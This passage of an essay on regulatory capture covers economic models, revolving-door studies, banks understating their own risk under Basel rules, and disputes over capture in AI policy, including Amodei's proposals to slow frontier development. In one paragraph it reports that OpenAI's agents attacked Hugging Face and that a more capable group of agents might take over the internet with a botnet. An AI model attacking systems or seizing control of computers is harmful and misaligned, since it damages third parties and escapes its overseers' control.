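Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the agencies that work for them. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, separated them in a model with three parties: a firm, an agency and Congress. Their argument, which Laffont and Tirole (1988) had already set out in a working paper, has four steps:

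1. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress does not. Congress needs the service, so it offers terms that would keep even an expensive firm in business. A cheap firm then makes an extra profit, R, which economists call a rent.
2. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the technology is cheap. If it reports this, Congress will lower the payment and the firm will lose R. The agency can't forge proof, but it can pretend that it found nothing.
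3. The firm will pay up to R for that pretence. Favours are an inefficient way to pay, because a secret payment risks prosecution and an official may value an expensive dinner at less than its price. If each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the agency can receive at most R/(1 + λ).
4. Congress must therefore reward the agency with at least R/(1 + λ) for disclosing what it found, or else make R smaller.

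Suppose R is $20 million and λ is 1, so that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $2. The firm can offer the agency favours worth at most $10 million. A reward of $10 million for disclosure is then enough to keep the agency honest, and the public still saves the other $10 million.

Congress could also reduce R by paying the firm closer to its actual costs. If an efficient firm could keep only half of the $20 million, the necessary reward would fall to $5 million. But the firm would also have less reason to cut its costs. In the model, Congress accepts some of this waste because letting the firm keep less makes collusion cheaper to prevent, so the public pays for the danger of capture even if no one offers a bribe.

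The agency's power in this model is its ability to withhold information from Congress, which is valuable only to groups that gain from Congress's ignorance. Customers who want lower prices have no reason to pay for the agency's silence, because they want it to report what it knows. But if production causes pollution, and Congress orders less production when it is unsure of the firm's costs, environmentalists and the firm both benefit from silence. Laffont and Tirole found that a stronger environmental lobby could then increase the firm's profit, as long as Congress could not shut the firm down.

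The model also implies that the public pays more when almost nobody outside the firm understands its technology. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's chance of discovering the truth depends on its budget for investigation. In the example with an efficient firm, the public pays $11 million on average if the agency succeeds nine times out of ten, and $19 million if it succeeds only once in ten. These figures include both the rewards for disclosure and the rent that the firm keeps when the agency fails. An agency that can't understand the technology at all has no findings to conceal, so the firm keeps the full $20 million without having to offer the agency anything.

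A regulator of frontier AI could end up close to that position if nearly all the specialists worked for the developers. Rewarding the regulator for honesty would achieve little until it could hire people able to investigate. Lawmakers could also make secrecy less profitable by keeping a product off the market until its maker proves that it is safe. But this rule would deprive the public of some safe products whose makers can't yet prove their safety.

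### Money, jobs, information and culture

Laffont and Tirole note that bribes, the most obvious way to influence an official, are uncommon. A company can more easily fund the election campaigns of politicians who control the agency's budget. It can also avoid criticising the agency in public, which many officials value. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that threats of lawsuits or political retaliation can frighten an official who would otherwise serve the public.

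Companies can also reward regulators with jobs. People call the movement of staff between agencies and the companies they regulate the revolving door. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why a company may prefer jobs to bribes. When a company openly hires a lenient regulator, the regulator's successors learn that it rewards leniency, which they would not learn from a secret bribe.

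Agrell and Gautier (2012) point out in *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* that conventional models of capture rely on bribes or future jobs. A company can also influence an agency by supplying the information the agency uses. Suppose an inspector needs to know how often a valve fails. Testing 1,000 valves would take months, but the manufacturer already has test results and offers them free. An overworked inspector may accept them even if they are less accurate. If the manufacturer chose favourable tests, it benefits without having done anything improper for the inspector.

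The law professor James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for influence through shared outlook, status and social ties. In his account, regulators tend to trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people with higher status, and listen to people they know socially. An official who once worked at a bank, admires successful bankers and meets them at school events may come to see the world as they do, even if no one offers the official anything. The official may still believe that they are serving the public.

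In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was making a prediction, so the letter isn't evidence that the commission did what he expected. Shared views are also ambiguous evidence of capture, since a regulator may agree with an industry because the industry is right.

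### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

Stigler and his followers worried mostly about rules that protect established companies from competition, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite result, in which an industry gets its rules weakened or left unenforced, corrosive capture, and they think most of the recent alarm has been about this kind.

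Finance provides plausible examples of capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that the banks and thrifts they supervised did not have to obey state mortgage laws. Barr (2025) recalled in *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* that, in the years before the 2008 crisis, the head of one financial agency posed with a chainsaw to show how keen he was to cut regulation. Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that the financial sector lobbies hard for weaker rules and often succeeds when the last crisis seems far away. But he also blamed short memories, honest miscalculation and innovation that moves faster than regulators, all of which can weaken regulation without any capture.

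Entry-barrier capture often works by raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule costs every company in an industry $10 million a year. That is 1% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year, but half of sales for one that sells $20 million. The large company may therefore welcome a rule that reduces its own profits slightly but drives out a competitor.

The economist Bruce Yandle named one version of this "bootleggers and Baptists", after bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI safety laws. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere, but argues that large companies can use those campaigners' concerns to get rules that burden smaller rivals.

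A rule can burden small companies and still be worth having. Small drug makers find clinical trials harder to afford than large ones do, but few patients would want untested drugs. A rule that exempts existing companies is more suspicious. Carrigan and Coglianese note that any such exemption, known as a grandfather clause, raises newcomers' relative costs. If the existing companies' products are just as dangerous, the exemption treats those companies too leniently and puts their rivals at an unfair disadvantage.

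### What would count as proof?

An industry that lobbies for a rule and then profits from it has not necessarily captured its regulator, because the rule may also be good for the public. Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims capture should do three things:

- Explain what the public interest is in this case, in terms definite enough for others to show that they are wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
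- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of the change.

The first requirement is often difficult to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the goals in the laws Congress has passed. This gives researchers a firm standard, but it can't reveal capture of Congress itself.

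Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closer than any other American case to meeting their standard. Economists argued that its controls hurt travellers, and a Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. The airlines had lobbied for the 1938 law that set up the system. Even so, Carpenter and Moss think no one has really proved that the airlines' actions caused the board's decisions.

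Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard, and they admit that it may miss some real cases. Companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public. In the classic account that Engstrom (2013) summarises, capture is a structural problem, because some groups organise much more easily than others. An industry could win year after year because no one else came to the hearings. Cultural capture is even harder to prove, since Carpenter and Moss require evidence that companies set out to change regulators' views for the companies' benefit.

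The standard suits accusations against a particular agency. Designing a new agency requires less proof, just as a shop can ask two people to count the cash each night without first showing that either is a thief.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million a year and prevents $900 million of harm, for a net benefit of $800 million. If the industry obtains a loophole and the rule then prevents only $400 million of harm, the net benefit falls to $300 million. The capture is weak because repealing the rule would still make the public worse off. If the rule prevented only $50 million of harm, the capture would be strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

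### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

The revolving door is easier to study than most channels of influence because careers leave records. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann analyzed decisions by American patent examiners, some of whom later worked for firms whose applications they had judged. Those examiners had granted their future employers' applications over 10% more often than one would otherwise expect.

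The examiners were more likely to have been lenient because they wanted jobs than because firms hired examiners who already understood and liked their work. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have employed them, especially in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the patents resulting from this leniency less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality.

Another study found the opposite effect. Ed deHaan and three colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend companies against the commission had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues: they tended to recover a larger share of the losses, and their cases were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant and to involve criminal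 proceedings. Law firms want to hire people who can win, and a government lawyer can show this by winning against a firm's clients. The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

Evidence from banking also gives little support to the idea that jobs are a reward for leniency. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used published CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 current and former bank regulators. More of them left for private employers when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs. The researchers suggest that banks want people who understand the rules, especially when breaking them is costly. This creates a different temptation for regulators, who can make their own knowledge more valuable by making the rules more complicated.

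Patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably differ because their future employers value different things. An examiner can please a firm by granting its patent, whereas a lawyer who loses cases on purpose looks incompetent to most law firms. The number of possible employers should matter too. Angering one company rules out a fifth of an official's possible employers in an industry of five companies, but only one in 500 in an industry of 500 banks.

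A blanket ban on industry jobs would remove the temptation, but it would also discourage experts from working for the government, especially where few people have the necessary skills. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a conditional rule is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. For example, an inspector might be free to join a company after reporting faults in its product, but have to wait two years after approving it. However, such a rule could tempt inspectors to report faults that don't exist.

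### Fewer powers or better-protected agencies?

Many of Stigler's followers conclude that governments should give agencies fewer powers, because an industry can't capture a power that doesn't exist. The argument is most convincing for powers whose main use is to limit competition. For example, once no board could refuse a new airline permission to fly a route, established airlines lost that way of keeping competitors out.

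The R Street Institute extends this argument to AI and prefers private rule-making. It expects private bodies to compete to set standards, and those that approve bad products to lose credibility and customers. One of its examples is credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, however, these agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments, as Barr recalled, and the sellers usually paid for the ratings. Competition made the problem worse when sellers could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. Private bodies might do better if the people at risk chose and paid them, but those people are as hard to organise as the 100 million who would lose $15 each.

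Carpenter and Moss object that deregulation can itself be the result of capture. An industry that wants weaker rules benefits if lawmakers respond to capture by abolishing the rules. In the concluding chapter of their book, they argue that the more extreme accounts, in which companies inevitably control their regulators, no longer have compelling evidence. They would rather protect agencies than abolish them, and contributors to the book discuss paid consumer advocates and court review. An advocate whose job is to represent the public has a reason to read a proposed rule even if it costs each person only $15.

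Stigler suggested that the way to get a different kind of agency was to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers", but he did not explain who would do this. Laffont and Tirole give the job to Congress, which they assume serves the public. They acknowledge that this assumption is oversimplified, because interest groups influence members of Congress too. An industry that has captured the legislature can prevent it from protecting the agency.

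Lawmakers can also keep an agency but limit what it may decide. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole (1988) compare a narrower mandate with a wider one when the regulator may side with the industry. The better choice depends on how much damage collusion would do and how well watchdog groups can challenge a proposed rule at a public hearing. Few watchdog groups can do this for a technology that only its builders understand, which favours a narrow mandate. But fixed rules go out of date quickly when the technology changes fast, and an agency with a narrow mandate can't update them.

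Unlike powers to limit competition, powers to inspect a company and publish the results give the public information that the industry would rather keep to itself. Abolishing the inspection and publication powers would let the industry keep that information secret, which it could otherwise do only by capturing the regulator.

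## Is AI policy being captured, and in whose favour?

Critics accuse AI developers of capturing policy in two opposite ways. Some believe the largest developers use fears about safety to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. Others believe companies use their money and expertise to weaken or block rules. Both groups could be right, because companies want different things, and a company may support one rule while fighting another.

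### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied industry influence on American AI policy through 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, and most of the others worked for universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone at companies that develop general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

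| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or lending them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
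| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring articles and hosting events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

A company can set the agenda without changing anyone's mind. If it runs a workshop for officials on the dangers of chatbots, those officials may spend less time on police use of AI. A company's published safety policy can also become the starting point for a law. One interviewee with experience in Congress said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

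Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One of the two reasoned that developers did not yet have successful businesses to protect, which is no longer true. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The study is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed. The counts show how many interviewees considered a channel important, but not how much any channel changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample was small and not random. Governments had also barely begun to regulate general-purpose AI, so there was little enforcement to study.

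Some later evidence supports the interviewees' concerns. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. That majority gives companies a good deal of control over the text, though it doesn't show that the standards are worse for the public. The biggest change since 2024 is that leading developers now publicly ask for binding rules, which has made the accusation about competition much more common.

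### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

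Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these steps alone. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

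Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between developers to slow down. It exists partly because rivals can profit from such agreements. Suppose two developers can each spend an extra $10 billion on a better model. If only one spends the money, it takes $15 billion of business from the other. If both spend it, neither gains business and each is $10 billion poorer. Each does better by spending, whatever the other does. An agreement to hold back would save each company $10 billion, but their customers would wait longer for a better model. The same agreement might also prevent a disaster, so nobody can tell from its terms alone why the companies signed it.

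American courts are reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement on pace could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei would therefore have had good reason to ask for the government's help even if safety were his only concern.

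David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied on 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that they already had selfish reasons to slow down, because customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits.

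Sacks is right that either company could slow down alone without anyone's permission. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman said much the same about OpenAI's safety work. But Sacks also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement between the two leading competitors would worry antitrust lawyers.

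The conservative commentator Erick Erickson took Sacks's side in a column for Townhall. He called Amodei's request for government help with antitrust law the strongest evidence for the accusation. He also argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit while a start-up can't. He added that Amodei had said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its models did more harm. At the end of the column, Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude had written nearly all of it after he asked it to draw the material together.

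Claude's authorship adds little to the case, since a user can get a chatbot to argue most positions. The column also makes at least one mistake, naming Dustin Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first large funding round. The company's 2021 announcement said Jaan Tallinn led the round and listed Moskovitz among the other investors. The argument about fixed costs is sound economics regardless of who wrote it.

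Everybody in this dispute has a stake in it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay, and Karpf notes that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The company joined the Nasdaq in November, according to *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that he had made a similar accusation in October 2025, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI. Erickson has no obvious commercial interest, but he was defending a political ally.

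Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, answers with Stigler's theory of regulation. That theory is a good reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely.

### From an agreement to a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved the proposal towards binding law at the end of November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier developers and would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, except for safety work. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for the harm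 they caused, which answers one of Erickson's objections.

A law would also weaken the cartel accusation, because companies that obey the same legal limit have not made an agreement with one another. Officials would set the limit and could tighten it against the companies' wishes. Developers could still lobby over the details, which they would know better than anyone else.

Anthropic has partly followed Sacks's advice to act alone. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is testing a 14-day waiting period. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A 14-day wait is also much easier for a company than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

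Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower change to antitrust law that would let AI companies share information about threats such as loss of control and cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that a source told Bloomberg the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Sharing a warning about an escaped agent restricts competition much less than agreeing on when to train the next model. But PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

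### Rules that exempt small companies

Developers often answer accusations of regulatory capture by pointing to thresholds that exempt smaller rivals. In a post archived by The Code, someone writing for Anthropic says the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help their challengers. The post cites California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported and which has a $500 million revenue threshold. But the post overstates the exemption, because the threshold applies only to heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish some information about it and report serious incidents, regardless of revenue.

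The choice of threshold determines who has to comply. Here are three invented companies under three possible rules.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Operations used to train its largest model | Rule for revenue above $500 million | Rule for training above 10²⁶ operations | Rule that requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $50 billion | 10²⁷ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
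| Challenger | $100 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Ordinary software company | $2 billion | 10²⁴ | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

Requiring both harms competition least, but it exempts the challenger's model, which may be as dangerous as the established developer's. A rule based only on computing power covers both models, but the challenger must pay for compliance before its product has earned much. Amodei proposed a rule based only on computing power in June 2026. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises it as compulsory outside testing for models above a computing threshold, with the government able to block their release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

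A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. Companies can also try to get the threshold raised. One interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues described efforts to do this in the EU so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Even a rule that burdens only the leaders can make their position more secure. Suppose a leading developer builds a new model every six months and a challenger is four months behind. If a 90-day wait delays each new model by the full 90 days, the leader's cycle grows to about nine months. The challenger does not have to wait while it is behind, so after one cycle the gap shrinks to about one month, the opposite of what the cartel accusation predicts. But if the challenger moves ahead, it has to wait too, so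 it can catch up with the leader but will struggle to build a long lead. That may suit a company that already has most of the customers, because customers have less reason to switch to a rival whose model is only slightly better.

A rule can favour established companies by requiring what they already do. One interviewee in the 2024 study suggested that large companies may want lawmakers to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* identifies this risk in the White House accord, which mentions that its measures could later become law. The six companies that signed it already have safety teams and outside evaluations, which a new competitor would have to set up.

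### Open-weight models

Safety rules can be especially hard for developers of open-weight models to meet. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. A law that required monitoring or recalls would therefore favour companies that sell access through their own servers, even if it never mentioned open weights.

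*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares this with brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could enter the market. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a generic drug copies a drug that regulators have already judged safe, while an open-weight model may be new and users can remove its safeguards. Regulators therefore have a safety reason to treat open-weight models differently from generic drugs, though competing developers also have a commercial reason to want this.

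Erickson's column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to the proposed rules. By the column's figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could easily afford an audit. A ban on publishing weights would hurt Meta much more than the fixed cost of compliance.

### Has the largest developers' campaign succeeded?

To prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics must define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this change and helped cause it. Critics of Amodei's proposals can meet the first requirement by defining the public interest as competition and access to open models. Someone who gave more weight to preventing a disaster would disagree with that definition, but it is specific enough to debate.

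The critics have much less evidence for the second requirement. By early December 2026 Congress had not created a licence for frontier models or allowed companies to coordinate their pace. California's law exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. The Trump administration has hardly acted as Anthropic's ally either. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration's export-control action in June effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

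Critics have shown that Anthropic has a commercial motive, but not that it intends to harm competition at the public's expense. For now, their accusation is a warning about what a future law might do. Amodei says he worked on research into AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. That makes it less likely that he invented his fears to protect the company, though people can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold.

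Developers reply that they have supported rules that bind them. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's law publicly before it passed, and OpenAI says it supports the FRONTIER Act. Such support is more convincing when the rule would place a heavier burden on the company. Anthropic had already published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one changed little for it. A law that let officials stop its training runs would burden it much more.

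A company's support doesn't make a rule bad. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont backed international limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It was the largest producer of these gases but was also well placed to sell their replacements. Countries agreed to limits the following year and later tightened them, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. DuPont's commercial interest was a reason to check its claims, and the science supported them.

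### Money and influence against regulation

Corporate lobbying for weaker rules has been easier to observe. In 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Altman was publicly calling for regulation at the time. Wei and colleagues cite this report among their evidence that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

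Industry also hired 85% of the people lobbying in Washington on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, and the total number of AI lobbyists had grown by 120% in a year. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Those figures cover lobbying on all subjects, and much of Meta's spending was unrelated to AI.

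Campaign money has grown faster. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would support candidates who shared its views on technology. One of the 2024 interviewees said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major donor, and the fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These totals show which side has more to spend, but not whether either side's money changed any votes.

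Industry lobbying does not always succeed. Several large technology companies lobbied for a proposal that would have discouraged states for years from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry did better in New York. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. In December she signed it after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the bill close to California's law.

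New York's law comes closer to meeting the test than anything in the cartel accusation. If the legislature's original bill represents the public interest, policy moved away from that interest and towards what the companies wanted, and they openly sought the change. The cause is less certain, because Hochul may have wanted to spare companies two conflicting sets of rules, which would also help the public by reducing wasted effort. If it was capture, it was the weak kind, because the law still requires developers to disclose more than they would have had to without it.

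### The federal framework that the public can't read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 4 August the White House went over a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

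Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither condition. Developers may submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and officials can classify the tests used to decide. The public doesn't know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the most powerful models.

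Both accusations fit some of these facts. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence, which suits companies that want weak rules. But smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so their makers avoid the review but can't get the approval. Nolan reports that some think this will help companies trying to catch up, while others think it will drive customers to the leading closed models.

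The framework is weak evidence of capture so far. Developers had no comparable federal framework before June, so even a voluntary review moved policy slightly against their interest in being left alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complains that the framework amounts to a "de facto licensing regime". There is no public evidence that the companies asked for the secrecy, and the government may have wanted it for national security reasons.

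Reviewing a draft with the companies it will affect is normal, since they can spot rules that won't work. But when an American agency makes a binding regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision. Researchers can then compare the proposal with the final regulation and see whose suggestions the agency adopted. They can't do that with the framework, because the White House has published neither the draft nor the changes that companies requested.

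## How have other industries done when they policed their own risks?

Researchers can use loan files, pollution reports and crash inquiries from older industries to compare a company's own account of its risks with what happened later. Banks, chemical makers, nuclear operators and Boeing all partly policed themselves, but they differed in who set the rules, who checked compliance, and what a company lost by breaking the rules.

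### Banks that calculated their own risk

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from large economies, agrees on capital standards that governments then write into law. Under its 1988 standard, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of an ordinary company loan, whether the borrower was a sound manufacturer or one close to bankruptcy. Banks had a reason to prefer the weaker company because it paid more interest and its loan required no more capital.

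Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks measure the risk of their own loans. A bank estimated each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay its debts within a year. The Basel Committee's formula turned this estimate into a capital requirement, which rose with the risk. Each bank thus supplied the most important number in the formula, and a lower number saved it money.

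National supervisors had to approve each model. A German bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to retest it every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which made close supervision difficult. A bank whose estimates turned out too low had to correct its model but faced no automatic penalty.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares German banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults up to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the new method, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its required capital for only some of its loans. Two of these banks might therefore lend to the same toolmaker and both estimate its chance of default, when only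 one of them would need less capital if its estimate were low.

Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. This cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks charged at least as much interest on the loans with lower estimates as on the others, which suggests that they knew the risk was no lower.

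The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. Among the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 at the actual default rate. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same borrowers. Using actual default rates for all loans under the new method would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

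Banks could underestimate risk without committing fraud. Their estimates for existing loans hardly changed when the new method began to apply, perhaps because a sudden drop would have alarmed the supervisor. The underestimates were worst for new loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, which a supervisor can't easily verify. They also discuss other explanations, including capture of the supervisor. An unforeseen recession is less likely, because it should have affected both sets of estimates for the same company.

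Only large banks could afford to measure risk with their own models, and those that did increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard method. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could reduce its measured risk by no more than 27.5% compared with the standard method.

Banks face an automatic penalty for underestimating their trading risk. A bank reports the value-at-risk of the shares, bonds and other assets it trades, which is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. It must hold capital of at least three times that figure. Supervisors count the days on which the bank loses more than it reported. If there are more than four in a year, the multiplier rises in steps, reaching 4 at ten days.

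A bank can still gain from understating its risk after the penalty is applied. Suppose an honest value-at-risk would be $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital at a multiplier of 3. A bank that reports $70 million needs only $210 million. Even if breaches raise the multiplier to 4, it needs $280 million, which is still less than if it had reported honestly, unless the supervisor also makes it change the model.

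*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter, meaning days when trading losses exceed the bank's own value-at-risk estimate. The average was slightly lower over the whole period (0.54), but far lower before the financial crisis (0.09) and much higher from 2007 to 2009 (1.52). Markets were unusually volatile in those years, so banks that estimated their risk honestly could also have had more breaches than expected.

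To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at what happened after a bank's own capital fell. A fall of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after they allowed for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. They also compared banks on either side of the four-breach limit. Banks just over the limit had less to lose from another breach because they had already incurred much of the extra cost of compliance. In the next quarter, they had almost five times as many breaches as banks just under it. This comparison assumes that a bank with five breaches doesn't have a much worse model than a bank with four.

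Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and under-reporting was strongest in a crisis, when bank capital is most valuable to the public. Supervisors still use the capital penalty. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more in capital after the market turmoil over American tariffs in April 2025.

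### Investment banks that could leave their supervisor

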